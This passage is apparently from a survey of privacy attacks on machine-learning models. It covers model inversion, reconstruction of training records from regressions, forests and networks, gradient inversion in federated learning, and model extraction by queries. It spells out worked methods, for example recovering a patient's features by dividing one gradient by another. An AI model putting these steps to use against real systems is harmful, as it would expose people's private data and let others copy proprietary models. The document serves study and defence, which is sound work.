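The first row shows that the identity comes from the network. In the other rows, some of the success comes from plausibly filling in a damaged photo, which the attacker could do without the network.

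When the same attack was run on a network that sorts chest X-rays into seven disease classes, the separate classifier assigned 71% of the reconstructed images to the intended disease. The older attack scored 14%, the same as guessing. But many patients have each disease, so even a perfect score wouldn't expose any individual patient.

A hospital that reduces overfitting to protect its patients from membership inference may make model inversion easier. Zhang and colleagues prove that the more a model's predictions depend on the hidden features, the more the model reveals about what those features typically are. In their experiments, more training data per class generally made networks both more accurate and easier to invert.

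Differential privacy didn't stop the attack either. On networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the attack still beat the prior alone at an epsilon of 0.1, a very strict setting. Differential privacy limits the effect of any single record, so it can protect each image of a 7 in the training data even though an attacker can still learn from the model what a 7 generally looks like.

### How much of the face is real?

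Later attacks use better generators and have much higher reported success. Most are evaluated in a similar way to Zhang and colleagues' attack, using a second classifier trained on the same private photos as the target. That classifier can make the same mistakes as the target. If one network wrongly classifies an image as a particular person, another network trained for the same task often does too, even if no human would see a resemblance.

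*Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) rescored 27 combinations of attack, target and public photos. Gemini 2.0, Google's general-purpose AI model, was shown each reconstructed image alongside four real photos of the target and asked whether they all showed the same person. On real photographs, Gemini accepted 94% of matching pairs and wrongly accepted 4% of pairs showing different people.

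| Attack and target network | Photos used for the prior | Success, standard classifier | Success, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18 | Modern portraits (FFHQ) | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18 | Faces in works of art (MetFaces) | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PPA, ResNet-152 | Modern portraits (FFHQ) | 86.8% | 30.3% |
| LOMMA, IR152 | Other photos from the target's dataset | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| LOMMA, IR152 | Modern portraits (FFHQ) | 77.7% | 44.9% |

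No attack reached 80% under the new scoring, not even those that had scored above 90% under the old one. In one test by Ho and colleagues, the standard classifier accepted 89% of the reconstructed images that didn't resemble the target, but fewer than 1% of real photographs of other people.

The attack's success depends heavily on the prior. The last two rows use the same attack and target network, but building the prior from other modern portraits instead of photos from the target's own dataset cuts the success rate from 79.8% to 44.9%. With a prior built from works of art, success falls to 1.6%, below the rate at which Gemini accepts strangers. The network can steer the search towards a person, but only among faces the generator can produce. The generator also fills in details the network ignores, such as the background or skin texture, so a sharp, realistic picture is not evidence that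 the network stored one.

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, argue that researchers underestimate the leakage. They changed the loss function of a standard attack and made its steps ten times larger. The attack's success rate rose from 82.3% to 96.9% against an undefended ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, another set of celebrity photos, and from 10.5% to 69.2% against a network with a defence that had seemed to work. That defence had mostly made the gradients harder for one particular attack to follow.

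These scores come from the standard classifier, so they probably count many images as successes that would fail Gemini's check. Smith and colleagues found that the scores depend heavily on which classifier does the scoring. They rescored the original attack's images with a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. On the undefended network, the success rate fell from 82.3% to 46.3%. On a target trained the same way as the new classifier, it rose from 43.0% to 90.1%. So attackers can do better than the usual tests suggest, but the usual scoring also counts many failures as successes.

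Networks that resist adversarial examples generally leaked more recognisable faces. Smith and colleagues suggest that the input gradients are responsible. In the resistant networks, these gradients visibly trace the eyes, nose and mouth, which gives the attacker a useful direction to follow. Gradients matter more for reconstruction than for membership inference.

These studies show that a generative prior makes deep networks vulnerable to inversion, but none of them tests the same generator against a traditional model. They therefore leave open whether the prior would work even better on softmax regression, which was already easier to invert without one.

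### Recovering records from traditional models

A k-nearest-neighbours model stores every training record, and a kernel SVM stores its support vectors, which are training records. An attacker who gets either model's file can read those records directly.

Stored records can also leak through queries. Kernel logistic regression works like a kernel SVM but returns probabilities. It compares an input with each of a set of stored training records and combines the similarities into a score for each class. Tramèr and colleagues built one that recognises handwritten digits and stores 20 of its training images. Each image has 64 pixels, which makes 1,280 unknown values, and the weights and constants for the ten classes add another 210. An attacker who sends an input gets back ten probabilities, each of which gives an equation in the 1,490 unknowns.

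Tramèr and colleagues used gradient descent on 50,000 equations, obtained from about 5,000 queries, to find values that reproduced the model's answers. They started from random images and assumed the attacker knew how many images the model stored. The recovered images clearly resembled individual training digits.

An attack on a second model, which stored all 1,257 of its training images, searched for only ten images and produced something close to the average image of each digit. The method recovers training records if the copy has room for all of them; otherwise it recovers typical inputs.

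Ordinary logistic regression doesn't store records, but an attacker who knows all the training records except one can calculate the missing one. At the exact minimum of the loss, the records' parameter gradients add up to zero, and each one is (p − y)x for the weights and p − y for the constant. The attacker adds up the gradients of the known records and gets a total S for the weights and s₀ for the constant. The missing record must cancel these totals:

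$$(p-y)\,x=-S,\qquad p-y=-s_0,\qquad\text{so}\quad x=\frac{S}{s_0}$$

Suppose the hospital's other 9,999 patients give a total of 0.2 for the constant, 12.6 for age and 48 for cholesterol. The missing patient is then 12.6/0.2 = 63 years old, with a cholesterol level of 48/0.2 = 240. For this patient p − y is −0.2. Since p can't be negative, y must be 1, so the patient had a heart attack and the model gave that outcome a probability of 0.8.

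In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) show that exact recovery of this kind works for linear, ridge and logistic regression, without any prior knowledge of the missing record. They call their attacker unrealistic, but study it because a defence that stops such a powerful attacker will also stop weaker ones. The hospital's model has 21 parameters, which give 21 equations, just enough to solve for one patient's 20 features and outcome. Two missing patients would leave 42 unknowns, too many for 21 equations to determine.

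A random forest can give up far more. Tree software often records how many training patients of each outcome reached each leaf, and every tree sorts the same patients in a different way. Take an invented forest of two trees, each trained on the same four patients:

| Tree | Leaf | Had a heart attack | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Smokers | 2 | 0 |
| First | Non-smokers | 0 | 2 |
| Second | Over 60 | 2 | 1 |
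| Second | 60 or under | 0 | 1 |

The first tree shows that both patients who had heart attacks smoke and the other two don't. The second shows that both heart-attack patients and one of the others are over 60. Together the trees determine all four records, which neither does alone. Each extra tree gives the attacker more constraints, even though averaging more trees is supposed to make a forest less dependent on individual records.

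Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, reconstructed training data from a random forest's leaf counts. They wrote the counts as constraints and used a constraint solver, a program that rules out impossible combinations until it finds records that fit. The attack uses only information that the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn stores with a forest. When every tree had trained on the full dataset, the solver recovered every record, even from forests with few trees.

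Most random forests train each tree on a random resample, so the attacker doesn't know how many times each patient appears in each tree, and the solver has to look for the most likely dataset. The attack, which uses no gradients, still recovered most of the data. The problem is hard in the worst case, and the experiments used small training sets with yes-or-no features. With a feature such as age, the thresholds in the trees would give the attacker a range instead of an exact value.

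### Recovering records from a network's weights

The calculation for logistic regression doesn't carry over to neural networks, because a network's loss has many local minima and training could have ended near any of them. Balle and colleagues therefore trained a second network to do the reconstruction. Their attacker still knows every record except one. The attacker trains many models, each on the known records plus a different extra record. The second network learns from these examples to reconstruct the extra record from a model's parameters. The attacker then gives it the target model's parameters to reconstruct the unknown record.

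The attack recovered recognisable photographs from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 55,000 parameters. The results were much better when the attacker knew the model's initial random weights. An attacker who knew that the owner had fine-tuned a public model would know the starting weights. The attacker didn't need to know the order in which training used the records, and the extra records didn't have to come from the same source as the training data.

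Differential privacy works well against this attack, even when epsilon is too high to prevent membership inference by an equally well-informed attacker. The attack depends on the influence of a single record, which is what differential privacy limits. Differential privacy failed against the attack on digit networks because that attack recovers features shared by the examples in a class.

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered training images without knowing any of them in advance. They used the same theoretical result as the later ImpMIA membership attack, that certain networks' parameters approach a weighted sum of gradients from the training records:

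$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

Φ is the network's output before conversion to a probability, and the label y_i is 1 or −1. In membership inference, the attacker has candidate records and only needs to find the coefficients λ_i. Haim and colleagues treat the records as unknown too. They start with random images and adjust the images and coefficients until the right-hand side of the equation matches the network's parameters.

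The attack is possible because the network is so large. Haim and colleagues used a network with about 4.1 million parameters to classify 500 CIFAR-10 images as animals or vehicles. Each parameter supplies one equation, and the unknowns are the roughly 1.5 million values in the images. The hospital's logistic regression would supply 21 equations for more than 200,000 unknowns. This is the clearest case of a network's capacity and gradients together exposing data that a small traditional model can't reveal.

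The attack recovered dozens of the 500 images, slightly noisy but easy to recognise. Ordinary model inversion on the same network gave only blurred mixtures. In a simpler test with 20 training points in two dimensions, the new attack found all 20 and model inversion found seven.

The conditions favoured the attack, though. The networks trained for a million passes over a very small dataset, starting from unusually small weights in the first layer. The image classifier classified only 77.6% of new images correctly. Even in theory, the attack can recover only records at the margin between the classes. Recovery also became harder as the training set grew. But the method also worked on a network that broke one of the theory's assumptions, and on networks trained on small batches in the usual way.

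A real attacker would also have trouble telling which reconstructions are good. Haim and colleagues ran the attack 100 times and got 100,000 candidate images, many of them noise. They picked out the good ones by comparing them with the training images, which an attacker wouldn't have.

Later work relaxed some of these limits. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim et al., 2023) extended the attack to convolutional networks, the standard design for images, and to networks with more than two classes. It also reported that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights meant to reduce overfitting, made more training images recoverable. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (Oz, Yehudai et al., 2024) attacked classifiers built on top of large pretrained image models. Its method groups similar candidate reconstructions to find the good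 ones, so the attacker no longer needs the training images to recognise a success.

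## What do updates shared during training reveal?

Updates shared during federated learning can reveal whole training records, and a single record is easiest to recover from the simplest models. An attacker who sees a logistic regression update computed from one patient's record can calculate that record exactly. Attacks on deep image networks in standard configurations mostly fail unless the server tampers with the model. Decision trees have no parameter gradients to share, but the statistics that hospitals exchange to train them can reveal much of the data.

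### Who sees the updates

In each round of federated learning, a central server sends every hospital the current parameters. In the simplest version, each hospital returns the average parameter gradient on a batch of its patients. The server combines these gradients to adjust the model. In federated averaging, each hospital takes several training steps and returns its new parameters. The server can then subtract the new parameters from the old ones to get the sum of the gradients multiplied by the step size.

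The server sees each hospital's update separately unless the hospitals use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the total. Some projects have no server, so participants send gradients directly to one another. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) points out that any participant can then attack its neighbours.

*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive servers from active ones, which alter the model to make it leak more training data.

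### Dividing one gradient by another

A linear layer multiplies its input x by weights w and adds a constant b, called the bias. Let δ be the error, meaning the rate at which the loss changes as the layer's total changes. The chain rule then gives:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}=\delta\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b}=\delta,\qquad\text{so}\quad x=\frac{\partial \ell/\partial w}{\partial \ell/\partial b}$$

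With an error of 0.2 and an input of (3, 5), the weight gradient is (0.6, 1.0) and the bias gradient is 0.2. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the input.

In logistic regression, the error is p − y, so the same division recovers the patient's features. The attacker also learns the outcome from the sign of the error. If the error is 0.2, y must be 0 and the model gave this patient a 20% risk. The same algebra recovers a missing patient from a finished logistic regression, but that attack requires knowing every other patient in the training data.

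Averaging gradients over a batch mixes the patients' records. If the batch also contains a patient with features (6, 2) and an error of 0.4, the average gradients are (1.5, 0.9) for the weights and 0.3 for the bias. Dividing them gives (5, 3), a mixture of the two patients. If the second patient's error is −0.4 instead, the result is (9, −1), which resembles neither patient. As with the finished logistic regression, the update's 21 numbers are too few to determine more than one patient's record.

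A neural network can leak more from a batch because the attacker gets another pair of gradients to divide from each hidden unit in the first layer. When units output zero for negative totals, a patient whose record doesn't activate a unit adds nothing to that unit's gradients. If only one patient's record in the batch activates a particular unit, the attacker can recover that record by dividing the unit's gradients.

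Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that division also works through several layers. If a network begins with fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer, an attacker can calculate a single record from its gradients as long as each of these layers has at least one nonzero error. The rest of the network can have any architecture.

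Labels are easy to recover too. In a classifier with several classes, the final layer's error for each class is the predicted probability, minus one if the class is correct, so only the correct class can have a negative error. In *iDLG*, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) used the signs of the final layer's gradients to extract labels with certainty. Their method applies to any differentiable model trained with cross-entropy loss, including traditional models such as softmax regression.

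### Searching for an image with the same gradient

Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The gradient adds up contributions from all these positions, so simple division no longer works. Zhu and colleagues turned the problem into a search:

1. Start with a random image x′ and a random label y′.
2. Calculate the gradient that they would produce.
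3. Adjust both to bring this gradient closer to the observed gradient g.
4. Repeat until the two gradients match.

$$\min_{x',\,y'}\ \big\lVert \nabla_\theta\,\ell(x',y')-g\big\rVert^2$$

The attack recovered small photographs almost pixel for pixel, including images from batches of up to eight. It also recovered sentences from a language model's gradients, with a few errors. But the networks still had their random initial weights. Zhu and colleagues also replaced the image network's usual units with smoother ones, because the search has to calculate how the gradient changes as the image changes.

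Geiping and colleagues made the attack work on more realistic networks. They compared only the directions of the two gradients, because gradients become very small as training progresses, and they added a mild penalty on noisy images. They measured image quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where each extra 10 decibels (dB) cuts the squared error to a tenth. On a trained 20-layer network, the new attack scored 14.0 dB and the older method 6.9 dB. On the untrained, simplified network used in earlier research, the older method was far better, at 46.3 dB against 18.0 dB.

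The new attack produced recognisable photographs even from a trained network with 152 layers, though some images leaked almost nothing. Extra depth gave little protection, and wider layers improved the best reconstructions. When Geiping and colleagues averaged the gradients of 100 small photographs, most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few still showed the object. A hospital therefore can't assume that a large batch protects every patient equally.

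### Servers that alter the model

A server can recover individual records from an averaged update by modifying the shared model. In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) added a small module to the model and obtained exact copies of records from large batches, without any search.

The server can isolate one patient's record by making all the units in an early layer measure the same quantity, each with a different threshold. Suppose the quantity is age, and a batch contains patients aged 52, 65 and 78. A unit with a threshold of 60 responds to the two older patients, and a unit with a threshold of 70 responds only to the oldest. The server sets the next layer's weights so that each patient produces the same error in every unit that responds. Subtracting the second unit's gradients from the first's then leaves only the 65-year-old's contribution, and division recovers that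 patient's whole record.

The attack fails for patients who fall between the same two thresholds. If 1,000 thresholds divide the population evenly, each patient in a batch of 100 has about a 91% chance of being alone in an interval. The server needs some similar data to place the thresholds. Logistic regression has only one unit, so the server can't separate patients this way within a single update.

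Hospitals can detect such tampering by checking for it. They have agreed on the model's structure in advance, so an extra module is easy to spot, as is a layer whose units all have identical weights. Newer attacks don't change the structure and instead train the shared model together with a secret decoder. Carletti and colleagues tested checks for improbable weights and for unusual changes in the loss and gradients, and report that these effectively detect four recent attacks, including some that their inventors had called stealthy. The checks need no change to the training procedure. But *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes servers that send an altered model to one victim only in selected rounds, so a hospital has to inspect every model before training it and skip any suspicious round.

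### When passive attacks fail

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a passive server could reconstruct training images from the updates of more realistic networks. It gave the attacker favorable conditions, including known labels and, in most tests, a batch of one image.

| Network | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
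| ResNet-18, normalisation before each convolution | Small photographs, batches of 16 | Recognisable |
| ResNet-18, normalisation after each convolution | Same, training mode | Failed |
| ResNet-18, normalisation after each convolution | Same, inference mode | Recognisable |
| Swin-T | ImageNet, one image | Partly recognisable |
| Swin-T | ImageNet, two images | Failed |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, one image | Failed |
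| YOLOv8-nano (object detector) | Training mode | Failed |
| YOLOv8-nano (object detector) | Inference mode | Faint shapes |
| RetinaNet, DETR (object detectors) | Either mode | Failed |

Normalisation seems to explain much of the pattern. Many networks rescale the values inside each layer using their mean and variance. In training mode, a common method, batch normalisation, calculates these statistics from the current batch, so the gradient depends on the hidden images in a more complicated way. In inference mode, the network uses stored averages instead, which makes the attack easier. Some earlier successes relied on inference mode, which a real project would be unlikely to use during training.

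A failed search can mean that the gradients don't contain the image or that the attacker searched badly. To tell these apart, Valadi and colleagues moved in small steps from random noise towards the real image. At each point, they checked whether a step towards the real image improved the gradient match more than any of ten random steps of the same size. For the three object detectors in training mode, at least one random step improved the match more 88% to 97% of the time. The gradient match therefore gives a search that starts from noise almost no guidance towards the real image. With ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T on small photographs, the match did improve towards the real image, but the attack still failed, perhaps because many other images fit the gradient about as well.

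These results don't show that federated learning is safe in general. Valadi and colleagues used one target image per setting and excluded attackers who have a generative model of realistic images. They also warn that medical projects often use small networks and low-resolution images, which resemble the configurations that leaked.

The results also don't cover tabular data. In a Swedish pilot project, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The privacy regulator concluded that the shared weights might expose patient information, and the providers didn't extend the project. The regulator's concern was reasonable in principle, since division can recover a single tabular record from a simple model. Whether it was justified in this case depends on details such as the model and the batch size.

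### Noise and diffusion models

Hospitals can add random noise to their gradients before sharing them, but enough noise to stop an attack may make the model much less accurate. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, noise with a variance of 0.001 reduced accuracy from 76.3% to 73.3% without stopping their attack. A variance of 0.01 stopped it, but accuracy fell to 45.3%.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, built an attack to get past such noise. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. At each step, the attacker nudges the image to bring its gradient closer to the leaked one. On celebrity faces and a small convolutional network, the attack reached 41.1 dB with no noise added to the gradient, compared with 17.1 dB for Geiping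 and colleagues' method. With a noise variance of 0.001, it still reached 24.1 dB. At 0.01, it fell to 15.0 dB, only about 1 dB better than the best earlier attack.

The scores for noisy gradients somewhat overstate how well the attack would work in practice. The reconstructions improved and then got worse as the attack began to fit the noise, and Meng and colleagues report the best image produced along the way. They identified it by comparing each image with the original, which a real attacker couldn't do.

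Meng and colleagues' results largely agree with Valadi and colleagues' about which networks leak, although Meng and colleagues' attack looks much stronger than those in the earlier comparison. Without noise, it scored 43 to 45 dB on fully connected networks, where an attacker could calculate the face by division anyway. On ResNet-18 it scored 10.8 dB, a poor reconstruction. Larger batches also weakened it, from 41.1 dB with one image to 24.5 dB with two and 12.1 dB with eight. A diffusion model helps an attacker cope with moderate noise, but it doesn't compensate for a network or batch size that makes the image hard to recover.

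### Convolutional networks and transformers

Transformers divide an image into patches and use attention layers to combine information across them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?*, compared transformers with convolutional networks of similar size on CIFAR-10. They scored images reconstructed from gradients by their structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. The transformer Swin-T scored 0.99 and the convolutional ResNet-50 scored 0.09.

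Attention can't be the whole explanation, because ConvNeXt-T scored 0.97 without it. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network that borrows other design features from transformers, including how it divides up the image at the start. Zhang and colleagues also attacked ViT-B, a transformer, using the gradients of one group of layers at a time. The first layers alone gave 67.4 dB, better than all the layers together (43.7 dB). The attention layers gave 39.6 dB and the final layers 19.0 dB.

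The algebra of linear layers explains why the first layers leak so much. ViT-B passes each patch through the same linear layer, then adds a set of trainable numbers that mark the patch's position. For a single image, the gradient with respect to those numbers is that patch's error. Because the attacker then knows every error, the linear layer's gradient gives linear equations for the pixels. The standard version, with 196 patches, has about 590,000 equations and 150,000 unknown pixel values, so the attacker should be able to solve them as long as no patch's error is a linear combination of the others'.

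Valadi and colleagues failed to reconstruct an image from ViT-B/16, but their attack searched for an image with a matching gradient and didn't try to solve these equations. Its failure therefore doesn't prove that the image can't be recovered from the gradients. They also cite an earlier attack, GradViT, that reconstructed full-size images from transformers with help from a pretrained convolutional network. With two or more images in a batch, however, the position gradients are sums of the errors from different images, and the equations can no longer separate them.

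The two studies disagree more directly about ConvNeXt-T, which resisted Valadi and colleagues' attack even on CIFAR-10. Both teams used small photographs, but Valadi and colleagues adapted the network's first layer to the small images. Small design choices like this can matter more than whether a network is a transformer.

### What federated trees share

Hospitals that train boosted trees together exchange different information. Depending on the software, they share whole trees, with their split points and leaf values, or histograms. A histogram divides a feature such as age into bands and gives two totals for the patients in each band, which the software uses to choose the next split. For a patient with predicted probability p and outcome y, the two quantities are:

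$$g=p-y,\qquad h=p(1-p)$$

Here g is the gradient used in gradient boosting, and h is the corresponding second derivative. Neither depends directly on the patient's features, so dividing one by the other doesn't recover a record. But their totals, G and H, reveal how many patients are in a leaf and what their outcomes were.

*TimberStrike* (Di Gennaro, De Lucia and colleagues, 2025) used this to reconstruct training data. Earlier attacks on federated trees targeted projects in which each party holds different features of the same people. In TimberStrike, hospitals hold the same features for different patients, and one of them is the attacker.

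The attack begins with the first tree, where the model gives every patient the same starting probability, often 0.5. Each patient then contributes 0.25 to H, so a leaf with H = 2.5 contains ten patients. A patient who had a stroke contributes −0.5 to G and any other patient contributes 0.5, so G = 2 means that three of the ten had strokes and seven didn't. The path to the leaf also reveals limits on their features, for example that all ten are over 60 with a body mass index below 29.

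Each later tree sorts the same patients differently. The attacker uses a solver to assign the reconstructed patients to leaves so that the totals match as closely as possible. Each assignment narrows the range of values a patient's features could have. Ferry and colleagues' attack on finished random forests uses similar constraints, but in boosting the totals also depend on the earlier predictions.

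Di Gennaro and colleagues tested five systems on a stroke dataset and a smaller diabetes dataset, using three participants and 100 trees. They paired each reconstructed patient with a real one and calculated the share of correct values. A numerical value counted as correct if it was close, such as within 3.8 years for age in the diabetes data.

| Data | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
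| Stroke, all features | 73.05% | 86.86% |
| Diabetes, all features | 54.45% | 73.37% |

Reconstruction accuracy reached 95.63% on the five most important stroke features. The attack worked best against systems that pool histograms and against one in which each participant shares trees it trained alone. With pooled histograms, the attacker reconstructs the patients of all the hospitals as one group and can't tell which hospital a patient came from. Increasing the number of participants from three to 30 made little difference.

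These percentages overstate what the attacker learned. Most of the stroke features are categories, so guessing the most common value for each would often be right. Pairing each reconstruction with a suitable real patient raises the score further. Only 4.87% of the people in the stroke data had strokes, so Di Gennaro and colleagues added artificial stroke patients to balance the classes. Many of the patients the attack reconstructed were therefore artificial.

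Their test of differential privacy also suggests that part of the attack's reconstruction accuracy comes from guessing. On the diabetes data, strong noise reduced that accuracy from 72.8% to 54.4%, while the model's AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.61. An attack that still gets half the values right when the model has lost most of its predictive power is probably guessing many of them. Weaker noise left the model with an AUC of 0.78 but reduced the reconstruction accuracy by only about two points.

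Di Gennaro and colleagues describe their results as in line with the best reconstruction attacks on neural networks trained on tabular data. Attacks on neural networks usually require the server's view of each hospital's update, which secure aggregation can hide. But TimberStrike uses only the information every participant receives to train the trees, so secure aggregation doesn't stop it.

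## How many queries does it take to copy a model exactly?

If the service returns confidence scores, an attacker can copy a logistic regression exactly with about one query per parameter. The hospital's model has 21 parameters, so 21 queries are enough. A decision tree takes tens of queries per leaf. Attacks on small neural networks have mostly needed between five and a few hundred queries per parameter, and hundreds of thousands or more when the service returned only labels. Traditional models are therefore usually easier to copy exactly than neural networks.

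An exact copy gives the same output as the original for every input. Its parameters can still differ, for example in the order of a network's hidden units. An attacker who can tolerate some mistakes in the copy may prefer to train an approximate one.

### Solving equations

An attacker who sees a logistic regression's probability p can convert it back into the weighted total, which gives a linear equation in the unknown weights and constant:

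$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b$$

With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, so the attacker needs d + 1 equations. Suppose a model has two features, and the attacker sends three queries:

| Query | Probability returned | ln(p/(1−p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5000 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b = 0 |
| (2, 1) | 0.8808 | 2 | 2w₁ + w₂ + b = 2 |
| (1, 3) | 0.1192 | −2 | w₁ + 3w₂ + b = −2 |

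Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w₁ = 2. Subtracting the first from the third gives 2w₂ = −2, so w₂ = −1. The first equation then gives b = −1. The attacker now has the whole model and can make predictions without querying the original.

Almost any three inputs would have worked, so the attacker can choose them in advance and send them in one batch. The number of patients in the training data makes no difference.

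Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions trained on several two-class datasets, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies predicted the same class as the originals on every test input, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. At Google's 2016 prices, copying one of these models would have cost less than 10 cents.

Amazon's service was slightly harder to copy because it sorted numerical features into bands before applying the regression. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges of the bands by changing one feature at a time and watching for jumps in the output. Copying a model trained on census data took 1,485 queries and two and a half minutes, and cost 15 cents. The edges also revealed how the training data was distributed, because Amazon placed them so that each band held an equal share of the records.

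The same approach works on models with more classes, but the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker trains a copy to reproduce the probabilities. For a softmax regression with five classes and 530 parameters, 530 queries gave a perfect match on the test inputs. Half as many queries still gave 99.75% agreement on random inputs, since each query returns five probabilities.

A neural network with 20 hidden units, trained on the same data, took many more queries. It has 2,225 parameters:

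| Queries | Queries per parameter | Agreement on test data | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 0.5 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 1 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 2 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 5 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

The network has about four times as many parameters as the softmax regression, but copying it took 21 times as many queries. Training a copy of a softmax regression leads to a single best solution, whereas training a copy of a network can get stuck at a solution that fits the answers only approximately. Extra queries make this less likely. Even the copy in the last row isn't quite exact, although it disagrees with the original on only about one random input in 10,000.

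### Following a tree's branches

Equation solving doesn't work on decision trees, because no formula connects a leaf's probability to the input's features. But Tramèr and colleagues realised that an attacker can use an exact confidence score to identify the leaf that produced it.

Suppose a decision tree gives a 50-year-old with a blood pressure of 150 a risk of 0.3127. The attacker changes only the age and sees a different risk at 20 and at 90. The attacker then repeatedly halves the intervals where the risk changes and finds that 0.3127 applies between the ages of 45 and 62. Doing the same for every other feature gives all the conditions for reaching that leaf. The search also finds inputs that reach other leaves, and the attacker explores those next until no new leaves appear.

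This path-finding attack can miss a branch if two leaves have the same score. A tree trained on the steak survey had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of prediction and score. After 3,652 queries, the copy agreed with the original on only 86.4% of random inputs.

BigML made the attack easier by accepting queries with missing features. When the tree reached a test on a missing feature, the service returned the prediction stored at that point. The attacker could therefore start with an empty query, find out which feature the tree tests first, and work down one level at a time. This method copied the steak tree perfectly with 4,013 queries. For a tree with 26 leaves that predicts whether borrowers are good credit risks, it reduced the queries needed from 1,722 to 1,150. Across the eight trees that Tramèr and colleagues tested, it took between 17 and 100 queries per leaf.

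### What hiding the scores costs the attacker

If the service returns only a label, the attacker can still find the boundary where the label changes. In the two-feature example, the label changes where 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 = 0. By moving between inputs with different labels and halving the gap each time, the attacker might find the boundary points (1, 1) and (0.5, 0). These give two equations:

$$w_1+w_2+b=0,\qquad 0.5\,w_1+b=0$$

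The weights and constant must therefore be in the ratio 2 : −1 : −1. The attacker can also tell from the labels which side of the boundary is positive, but not how large the weights are. A model with weights of 20 and −10 and a constant of −10 would give the same labels with much more extreme probabilities. An attacker who copied the hospital's model this way could therefore predict who it would label high-risk, but not the probability it would give each person.

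The hospital's model has 20 features, so the attacker needs 20 boundary points. If each takes 20 queries to locate, the attack takes about 400 queries instead of 21. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, this type of label-only attack on logistic regression took an average of about 2,050 queries, 50 times as many as with confidence scores. For softmax regression, they trained copies on the labels and needed about 100 times as many queries to reach 99.9% agreement. They didn't test label-only attacks on trees.

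Rounding the scores is a weaker defence for regression models. If the service in the example had rounded its probabilities to two decimals, the attacker would have calculated weights of 1.99 and −1.00 and a constant of −1.00. Rounding hinders the attack more when probabilities are close to 0 or 1, because 0.996 and 0.9999 both become 1.00. In the experiments on softmax regression, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect. Rounding to two or three made the copies less accurate, but still far better than copies made from labels. Trees that predict a class benefited more, and for most of them, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the path-finding attack because more leaves had the same score.

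### Copying a forest from its explanations

A random forest's averaged score doesn't identify a single leaf. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that an attacker could get only a rough copy of a forest, though they didn't attack one. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) showed that an attacker can copy a forest exactly if the service explains its predictions with counterfactuals.

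A bank might tell a rejected applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval. If the only change needed is raising their income to £30,000, the model must have a threshold there. One answer reveals the exact threshold, which would otherwise take a series of queries to estimate.

The attack works on regions of possible inputs:

1. Start with a region that contains every possible input.
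2. Query its centre and ask for the nearest input in the region with a different prediction.
3. If there is one, split the region at the threshold it reveals, and repeat the process on each part.
4. If there isn't one, the whole region has the same prediction and needs no more queries.

For a model that predicts "high risk" above age 60 and "low risk" otherwise, the attack takes three queries. One finds the threshold, and the other two confirm that nothing changes on either side of it. The final copy is one large tree that predicts the same classes as the forest but does not reproduce its probabilities.

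The worst case is much more expensive. If the model has s_i thresholds on feature i, Khouna and colleagues' bound on the number of queries simplifies to:

$$2\prod_i (s_i+1)-1$$

With one threshold on each of 20 features, that is about 2.1 million queries. An attacker who already knew the model might need only 41 to confirm it, because the minimum for n thresholds is 2n + 1. Khouna and colleagues prove that no attack that splits up the inputs this way can guarantee a better ratio of extraction queries to confirmation queries.

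Their experiments on forests took far fewer queries. They used COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants:

| Trees in the forest | Nodes in total | Queries for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

Large forests contain a lot of repetition, so the number of queries grows much more slowly than the number of nodes. But COMPAS was also an easy test because it has only five features, three of them binary, which leaves few possible thresholds. On single trees, the attack's advantage over path-finding was smaller for large trees trained on data with many features.

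The attack also requires the service to return the nearest possible counterfactual and to let the attacker restrict the search to a chosen region. Many explanation tools return a reasonably close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

### Finding where a network bends

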